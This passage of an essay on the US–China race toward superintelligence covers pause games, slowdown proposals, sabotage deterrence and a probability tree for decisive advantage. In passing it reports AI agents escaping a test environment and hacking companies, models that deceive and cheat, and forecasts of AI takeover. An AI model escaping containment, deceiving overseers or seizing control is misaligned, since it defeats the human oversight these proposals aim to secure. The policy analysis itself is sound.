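A pause is harder to achieve when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both states made the same choice, with σ at 0.2 and W and C still at 1. The leader then does best by pausing, even if the follower races. But the follower gets 0.24 by racing while the leader pauses and only 0.20 by pausing too, so it races.

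Roussel and colleagues call the pause in their game a moratorium, but it gives two equal rivals an even chance of getting superintelligence safely, so one state could still gain a decisive advantage even if the pause is stable. The result also depends on the assumed 15% risk, which sets both how dangerous racing is and how much faster it is. If that risk were 5%, a mutual pause at σ = 0.1 would be stable only if C were at least 2.93.

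In the game, states become more willing to pause as they take loss of control more seriously. Roussel and colleagues think this is happening. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and a declaration of concern about AI that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Both are signs of concern, but none of the 28 governments stopped developing AI, so they may still value the prize more than they fear the danger.

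### Why racing can look like the safer choice

People who favour racing think countries developing AI face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, trace this view to four assumptions: that someone can build very powerful AI soon, that controlling it while rivals don't gives a decisive advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets this advantage, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. If all four are true, a country that holds back may end up ruled by one that didn't.

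Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, a fear that Rendall and colleagues call reasonable even though they criticise his plan. He also argued that being ahead makes AI safer because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country nine months ahead could spend six months on safety and still be in front, but a country whose rival is a week behind might not feel able to stop. This fits the uneven version of the game, in which the leader chooses to pause.

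Amodei's coalition of democracies would also depend on being ahead. He has since come to favour a slower pace, but still wrote in November 2026 that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants democracies to slow down together while export controls keep China behind. A plan like this avoids much of the danger of a close race, but it works only while the lead is long enough for democracies to slow down without being overtaken.

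Another argument for speed is that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so slowing AI would also slow the work of making it safe. Amodei found this persuasive in 2023, when he thought slowing down to study AI's risks would be like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He no longer finds the argument persuasive, because today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, and researchers could learn a great deal from them in an extra year or two.

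### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. As Roussel and colleagues summarise the argument, a race makes war between great powers and loss of control so much more likely that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy. Katzke and Futerman therefore regard the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. The second column of the table describes such a dilemma.

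If superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, countries have a reason to race for it, but a country's rivals have a strong reason to attack before it succeeds. Rendall and colleagues also cite *The Manhattan Trap* for the danger that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simpler game to show how the case for racing weakens. In the version that favours racing, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because it may not lead to a decisive advantage. A state then does no better by racing alone than if neither races, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

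That is true only in a narrow sense. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races, so it would race if it saw any chance that its rival would. But if the value of racing alone were slightly lower, at 2.5, a state should race only if it thought its rival had more than a one-in-three chance of racing. The argument against racing therefore depends on being able to influence the rival's choice, which is what they go on to argue.

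Rendall and colleagues think a race would expose the United States to three dangers, one of which is that China might win. The American advantage in chips makes this less likely, but China could steal a model or make better use of the chips it has. A country that starts a race because it fears being dominated may therefore bring about its own domination.

The second danger is war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack now, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might take that risk again if its rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

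The third danger is losing control of AI. Developing AI without regard for safety is faster, so the least careful competitor may finish first. If a race doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails them.

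The loss-of-control argument is strongest when the competitors are close together. Aschenbrenner answers that the leader can use its lead to slow down, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that the American government would want to. They also object that his plan assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms the United States offered.

### Whether China is racing

The United States talks about a race more openly than China does. Its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended developing artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

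The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined China's public statements, investment and use of resources, and found no support for the view that China is racing to superintelligence. He concluded that people and organisations associated with the United States had created and promoted almost all of that story. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from policies based on a foreign threat.

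Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that in 2025 governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies gave away many of their best models. A state trying to gain a decisive advantage would probably invest more, keep researchers from moving abroad, and stop companies from giving away their best models. However, the free models are weak evidence that Chinese companies in particular are not seeking such an advantage, because a company that is behind has no lead to protect and may release its models to win users. It might become more secretive if it caught up.

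Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. A large company racing for commercial reasons is different from a state seeking world domination, but the Chinese government could later take over what Alibaba builds.

Public evidence can't rule out a secret Chinese programme, but a very large one would need chips and data centres that are hard to hide, and China is short of advanced chips. Most likely, China wants to compete in AI and avoid dependence on the United States but hasn't organised its economy around reaching superintelligence first. The United States hasn't done so consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its advanced H200 chips to China. Either country could change course quickly if it came to believe the other was racing.

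### If the prize is out of reach

Suppose both states race because they expect the winner to take everything, when in fact the loser would get 80% of what the winner gets. Using the game's figures with C at 1, each state's expected payoff is 0.90 if both pause and about 0.62 if both race. Racing lowers the payoff this much because a race can still end in catastrophe even when the winner can't dominate.

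If progress stalled, some of the effort put into the race would be wasted. According to Chan and colleagues, leading AI companies are spending more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme combined. Not all of that money would be lost, because the data centres could still run useful AI. Lost time for safety research and lost trust between governments would be harder to recover.

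A stall might also leave the two sides in a standoff, with AI of similar ability and large numbers of autonomous weapons. Neither could be sure that the other had stalled too. If public models stopped improving, a government might suspect that its rival was keeping better ones secret and continue racing as a precaution. Intelligence agencies would have to show that progress had stopped inside the rival's laboratories, which is much harder than showing that no new product has come out.

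The third possibility is that one side ends up ahead, but not far enough to impose terms. China would have little reason to accept Aschenbrenner's proposed settlement if it expected to catch up within months. The leader would have to compromise or try to use its advantage before losing it. The follower would be in much less danger than it had feared. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI gives no decisive advantage, the losers can't be dominated, at least if they act together, and may catch up in time.

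### Tools for slowing down

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, AI workers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the signatories included senior executives.

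In the text Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories asked the American government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Their reason was that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Such tools would apply at the stage when AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up. Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and ways for data centres to pause particular automated research jobs. Governments could check compliance through required reports, independent auditors and closer oversight of data centres.

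The tools might not be ready in time, or a government could abuse them. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. This would be especially bad, because rules meant to prevent domination would help the government and that company achieve it.

The companies have since moved closer to agreement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. If they meant it, they are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, since each would accept a slowdown that also bound the others. But endorsing a slowdown requires no sacrifice until a company has to delay a model, and Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles that only governments can remove.

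### A wait before each model helps build the next

Amodei's November proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop its successor, and would let the government block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait for its own models and delayed pretraining its next one by at least six weeks.

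The wait would set a minimum generation time, the length of each round of improvement. If training takes three months and everything else takes no time, a company can complete four rounds a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce that to between 2.0 and 2.4.

The effect would be much larger if automated research made training faster. If training runs took one week, a company could complete 52 rounds a year without a wait, about 17 with Anthropic's 14-day wait, and four or five with the proposed wait. With a wait, infinitely many rounds could not fit into a finite time, so one of Ord's two conditions for a singularity would not be met. Progress could still speed up if each round brought larger gains.

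Evaluators working inside the companies could check compliance by inspecting records of which models had worked on research and when. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, and considers them the key to verifying any commitment to a slower pace. Compliance would be hardest to check when a company made many small improvements to one model, none large enough to trigger the wait, or used a partly trained version to help with its successor.

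The wait could also fail if it bound only American companies. The best Chinese open model is about three months behind, so one or two waits could use up the American lead if Chinese companies kept working at the same pace. America's larger supply of chips would offset some of that loss. But a president who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything is unlikely to accept the risk without similar limits on China.

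David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Required audits and risk assessments could have this effect because they cost a small company more relative to its size. The wait is a less convincing example because it would apply mainly to the companies with the strongest models.

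Sacks also thinks the laboratories can slow down without new laws. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he would rely on product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, rather than a system of government approval. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic," referring to fears about AI.

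Anthropic's 14-day wait partly supports Sacks, because it shows that a company can slow down alone. But Anthropic chose a wait less than a quarter as long as the shortest one it wants the law to require, as one would expect if a company can wait longer without falling behind only when its competitors wait too. Liability could discourage ordinary carelessness, but it gives little protection against a disaster that costs more than a company could pay, and none against a company or government powerful enough to ignore the courts.

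### An international halt

A halt that covered the United States and China would remove the danger of one country slowing down while the other caught up. Rendall and colleagues list proposals for international restrictions on AI development, including *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose such an agreement in more detail. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the size of training runs and ban dangerous AI research, but let people keep using AI that is already safe.

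These restrictions would block the step from present systems to superintelligence, whether or not automated research would have caused an intelligence explosion. They would do less to reduce the advantage of running more copies of existing AI. The United States could still use its larger stock of chips in its economy and armed forces, unless the agreement also limited that use.

Verification matters so much because the two governments don't trust each other. In the first case of the race game, a state that secretly breaks a mutual pause gets 0.57 instead of 0.50. Suppose that if inspectors detect the violation early, the other state races too, and the violator gets only 0.28. Breaking the pause is then worse than keeping it when the chance of early detection is above about one in four.

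This figure is encouragingly low, but it assumes the honest state can restart before it loses any ground. During an intelligence explosion, a secret project could gain years' worth of progress in three months, so inspectors would have to find it within weeks.

Large training runs are probably the easiest activity to monitor, since they need many advanced chips and a lot of electricity. Satellites can find big data centres but can't see what the computers are doing. Even the estimate of computing power at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has a fourfold range. An agreement would therefore need inspectors inside data centres, records of chip sales, or devices that report how the chips are used. A small group of researchers working on better algorithms would be much harder to detect.

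Better algorithms would also make a fixed limit on training less effective over time. If efficiency kept tripling every year, training a system that would break the limit today would take 1/243 of the computing power five years later. The states would have to keep lowering the limit or stop most of the research that makes training more efficient. Rendall and colleagues expect that actors will eventually be able to develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a halt might delay a decisive advantage for years but not prevent it permanently.

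Enforcement is the least developed part of such plans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but note that few concrete proposals are likely to work on major powers. A state that expected to dominate the world within a year might not care about sanctions. Penalties would work better early on, when the advantage was still distant and uncertain.

Even if the halt failed, sharing safety research could make whoever won the race less likely to lose control of their superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither country wanted the other to have an accident. Sharing research would reduce the danger of a race but wouldn't stop the winner from using a superintelligence it controlled to dominate others.

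### Deterrence by sabotage

If states can't agree to stop, each could threaten to stop the other. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, a state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would secretly sabotage the project, launch open cyberattacks on it, or as a last resort bomb its data centres. Each government would expect the same response to its own project, so neither would try to build superintelligence.

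The threat of attack would block large, visible projects just before they produced an advantage. It would need no treaty or inspectors, because each side would rely on its own spies. But the spies would have to detect an acceleration that even METR, with access to Anthropic's staff and internal data, could measure only roughly. A foreign government would know much less and might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

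Deterrence also requires each government to believe that the other fears superintelligence enough to attack over it. If Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was science fiction, they wouldn't expect an American attack on a Chinese data centre, so the threat wouldn't deter them. It is also hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop research that looks harmless, as Rendall and colleagues observe.

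The threat could become more dangerous as AI projects got better at resisting hackers and saboteurs, because missiles would be the only way left to carry it out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government firing on a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced system there. Better algorithms and training spread across many small sites would also leave fewer large targets, so the threat would probably slow AI for a time but not stop it permanently.

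Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether such threats or an unrestrained race would be more likely to cause nuclear war. Sabotage looks safest when used to enforce an agreement. If both governments had already accepted a limit on training and allowed inspections, each would know which projects the other might attack and could prove that its other data centres were within the rules.

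## How to combine the steps into an estimate

A decisive strategic advantage from AI would require several steps to happen in turn, and nobody knows how likely each one is. We can estimate the chance of the whole outcome with a probability tree, by estimating the chance of each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened, then multiplying. This shows which disagreements affect the answer, though it can't remove the uncertainty.

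### Two routes to dominance

One route to a decisive strategic advantage is an intelligence explosion. It has four steps: AI takes over nearly all AI research, progress accelerates greatly, the leader's advantage lasts long enough to use, and that advantage is large enough for world domination. A burst of progress that fades after a year should count as a great acceleration, because it could give the leader a dangerous advantage before it ends.

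The other route applies if there is no explosion, either because progress stalls early or because automated research speeds it up only modestly. On this route, economic feedback makes one country or alliance so much richer than everyone else that it can dominate them.

The table gives two sets of inputs for the probability that someone gains a decisive strategic advantage by 2050. They are round numbers that show how the arithmetic works, not estimates. The lower set gives a total of 6.6% and the higher set 33.1%. The last two columns show what happens to each total when only that row's input is switched to its value in the other set.

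| Step | Lower set | Higher set | Lower total becomes | Higher total becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7.2% | 29.8% |
| Progress accelerates greatly | 0.4 | 0.7 | 8.2% | 26.6% |
| The lead survives | 0.4 | 0.7 | 9.1% | 21.8% |
| The lead suffices for domination | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.0% | 19.9% |
| Without an explosion, economic feedback produces dominance | 0.15 | 0.3 | 9.8% | 29.8% |
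| Economic dominance suffices for domination | 0.3 | 0.6 | 9.8% | 29.8% |

In the lower set, the explosion route has a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.034. The chance of an explosion is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, which leaves 0.72 for no explosion, so the economic route has a probability of 0.72 × 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.032. The total is about 7%. In the higher set, the probabilities are 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.265 for the explosion route and 0.37 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.067 for the economic route, or about 33% in total.

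The economic route accounts for half of the total in the lower set but only a fifth in the higher one, so it matters most to people who doubt there will be an explosion.

The tree leaves out the possibility of slow economic domination after an explosion that gave nobody a quick victory. If slow domination were as likely after such an explosion as it is without one, the totals would rise to about 8% and 40%. The tree also covers only advantages that people hold, so the risk that an AI system takes over the world for itself needs a separate estimate.

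### Which disagreements matter most

In both sets, the result depends most on whether an advantage would be enough for domination. The answers for the two routes are related, because on either route the leader has to overcome other countries' nuclear weapons. Someone who becomes more confident that nuclear deterrence would fail should probably raise both inputs. Raising both from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the lower total to 13%, and cutting both from 0.6 to 0.3 halves the higher total to 17%.

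The chance of an explosion matters less to the estimate than the amount of public argument about it would suggest. With the lower inputs, the estimated chance of a decisive advantage is 12% if an explosion is certain and 4.5% if it is ruled out. With the higher inputs, the figures are 42% and 18%. Someone with the higher inputs who ruled out an explosion would therefore still give a decisive advantage a higher chance than someone with the lower inputs who was certain of an explosion.

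This ranking partly reflects the ranges in the table. Automation moves the result least because its two values, 0.7 and 0.9, are close together. It would move the result more for someone who thought AI had only a one-in-five chance of taking over AI research.

### Where the published forecasts fit

Most recent forecasts concern whether AI will take over AI research and whether progress will then accelerate. For example, Chan and colleagues write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, but they give no probability. They extend the trend in METR's time horizons, which they say have doubled about every three months since 2024.

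The forecast could still hold if the trend slowed. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026. If horizons doubled every five months, they would reach about three and a half months of full-time work by June 2028, compared with about five weeks at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. But a horizon is the length of task that a model completes only half the time, so even a horizon of several months would not show that AI could run a research programme without people.

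The AI Futures Project forecasts something closer to full automation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down much. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecast covers only automation, not how much progress would accelerate afterwards.

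The group's view had changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their timelines had hardly moved. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's assessment that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this assessment that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. At the bottom of that range, AI alone would have made progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

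Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has forecast automation and acceleration together. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance of a software explosion within three years, meaning something like ten years of progress in six months. Patel's summary lists Erdil's estimate as about 20%, and Kokotajlo's as more than 50%, for an explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert.

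These figures compare with a 28% chance of an explosion in the table's lower set and a 63% chance in the higher one. The table runs to 2050, so Erdil could accept either figure without contradiction. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil expected AI that could replace a remote worker only around 2045. So even one of the better-known sceptics of short timelines now expects major changes somewhat sooner than before.

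Ord was more doubtful in July 2026. He thought an intelligence explosion was credible but probably wouldn't happen, which would put its chance below 50%. His median date for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from about three years away to more than a century away. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the pace of scientific progress.

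Patel changed his mind in the other direction, toward shorter timelines. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He doesn't give probabilities for these dates.

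Patel's main argument is that AI research resembles the part of mathematics AI does best. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, but AI companies mainly want to know whether a training method works. Trying huge numbers of combinations of existing ideas would therefore be more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, two years earlier. If so, persistent searching by AI might have found it sooner. But hindsight makes the right combination look easier to pick out than it was, and testing combinations in AI research costs much more than checking proofs.

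The shortest timeline comes from Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He also puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. The takeover figure is a forecast of people losing control, a separate risk that the tree leaves out.

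Several of these forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down, so a reader who uses one in the tree has to allow for the chance that somebody does. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule out superintelligence for the next year, for example, Christiano's one in three becomes about 23%.

None of these is a forecast of a decisive strategic advantage. They also give little information about whether a lead would last or be enough to provide that advantage, the two questions that affect the total most. Kokotajlo's 2019 estimate of at least 30% for a single AI project comes closest to such a forecast, but he later found a serious flaw in the argument behind it.

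### How much weight the forecasts deserve

The November forecasts rest largely on the same evidence, so they are not independent warnings. Patel cites METR's finding and the recent mathematical results. Christiano cites both as well, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). The AI Futures Project relies on METR's estimate, as does Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra argues that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. The forecasters also helped one another. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, for working on the essay, and Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments.

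Four forecasters who update on the same measurement provide little more evidence than the measurement itself. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. If METR later revised its estimate downwards, all four forecasts should shift in the same direction.

The forecasters' past record is a reason not to dismiss them. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a company leader predicted something within six months,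 a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months.

That record covers what AI can do, so it gives some reason to raise the estimated chance that AI will take over AI research. It is a much weaker guide to whether a lead in AI would overcome a nuclear deterrent, since no forecaster has a record on questions like that.

### Mistakes in combining the steps

A common mistake is to multiply the steps' probabilities as if the steps were unrelated. Suppose that once AI takes over AI research, a fast world and a slow world are equally likely. In the fast world, the chance of a great acceleration is 0.7, the chance that the lead survives is 0.6, and the chance that it is enough is 0.5. In the slow world, the chances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, as in the lower set, and multiplying them gives 4.8%. But the chance of all three is 21% in the fast world and 0.2% in the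 slow one, so the true overall chance is 10.6%.

The tree needs the chance that a lead would survive given an explosion, so it is a mistake to use the average chance of survival. An explosion is evidence of being in the fast world, so the correct inputs are 0.4, 0.55 and 0.48. These raise the total for the lower set from about 7% to about 11%.

There is good reason to expect such a link because, as Ord notes, faster self-improvement makes it more likely that the winner takes all. But some links work in the opposite direction. Christiano thinks AI companies' security is too weak to stop theft and would take at least months to fix, perhaps six to 12. An explosion in the next year would therefore begin while the leader's models and methods were easy to steal, so the leader would be less likely to keep its lead than in a later explosion. A sudden explosion would also give the leader less time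 to build weapons before rivals caught up.

People can make almost any claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Suppose someone who thinks a lead has a 70% chance of surviving is asked to consider five ways it could fail: rivals copy the technology, steal it, develop their own, attack the leader's data centres or force it into an agreement. An 80% chance of avoiding each one sounds generous, but multiplying the five chances gives only 33%. To match the original 70%, each chance would have to be about 93%.

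Long lists can also make an estimate too high. Ten routes to domination with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance that at least one succeeded, if they were independent. A useful check in either case is to estimate the whole outcome directly and compare the two answers. If they differ widely, at least one of them is wrong, and the forecaster should find out why before averaging them.

Another mistake is to treat a stall in one skill as a stall in AI generally. In Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a reader who uses AI at work every day reports nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel himself has long argued that models are less useful because they learn poorly on the job. But AI could remain frustrating in many office jobs while becoming excellent at AI research, where companies have detailed records of their own work and can test many results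 quickly.

An estimate should account for which steps of the tree a stalled skill affects. A stall in choosing research directions would make full automation less likely. A stall in robotics would make it harder to turn a lead into weapons and would slow the economic route, but it might hardly affect AI research. Likewise, rapid progress in mathematics doesn't show that AI could plan a successful disarming strike.

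The most harmful mistake is to treat a forecast of a stall as a reason not to prepare. Even the lower set implies about a one-in-fifteen chance of world domination, and few governments would ignore that chance of a major war. Ord doubts there will be an intelligence explosion but still favours a moratorium on superintelligence. Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so anyone who waits for an explosion to begin would be too late. They suggest preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges, so that less is lost if progress does stall.

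### What should change the estimate

Five indicators help estimate different steps of the tree. Generation time and efficiency gains are mainly evidence about acceleration, and AI's share of research is mainly evidence about automation. Followers' lag is evidence about whether a lead would survive, and reinvestment in hardware matters on both routes.

| Indicator | Recent reading | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |
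|---|---|---|---|
| Generation time | Training a leading model can take three months or more | Rounds keep getting shorter, especially pretraining | Rounds stop getting shorter, or rules impose a wait between them |
| Efficiency gains | Software efficiency roughly triples each year | The yearly gain grows without more staff or chips | The yearly gain shrinks despite much more automated research |
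| AI's share of research contributions | 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, with only high-level supervision | The share approaches 100% and progress speeds up with it | The share levels off, or rises without speeding up progress |
| Lag of followers | The best Chinese open model is about three months behind | The lag grows, or stays the same while progress accelerates | The lag shrinks faster than progress accelerates |
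| Reinvestment in hardware | China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined | The leader turns more of its income into chips than its rivals can | Rivals' computing power grows faster than the leader's |

Reading the indicators together is safer than reading them one at a time. A rising share of research done by AI means little if efficiency gains stay the same, because a shortage of chips for experiments may be holding research back. A three-month lag means a much larger gap in capabilities if progress is ten times as fast. A shrinking lag lowers the risk of domination even if it results from theft, although putting powerful AI in more hands may increase other dangers.

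Hardware is the hardest indicator to interpret, because concentration within a country differs from concentration between countries. In *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discuss how Anthropic and OpenAI could control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years. The two companies earn more from each chip than others do, so they can outbid other buyers. Their control of so much computing power would make American economic dominance more likely. It is less clear that it would help a single company dominate, since each of the two would have a powerful rival in the same country.

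To see how far one observation should move the total, suppose someone with the lower inputs learns that efficiency gains have doubled with no increase in staff or chips, and considers this three times as likely if a great acceleration is coming as if it isn't. Their odds of a great acceleration rise from 2:3 to 2:1, which raises its probability from 0.4 to 0.67, but the total rises only from 6.6% to 8.0%. If they also conclude from the news that a lead would be larger, and raise the chance that it would suffice from 0.3 to 0.4, the total reaches about 10%.

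News of a change may also arrive late. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when overall progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in early November 2026 that it might imminently meet this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR published this nearly four months later. If research ran ten times as fast as it does today, a delay that long would hide more than three years of progress at today's pace.
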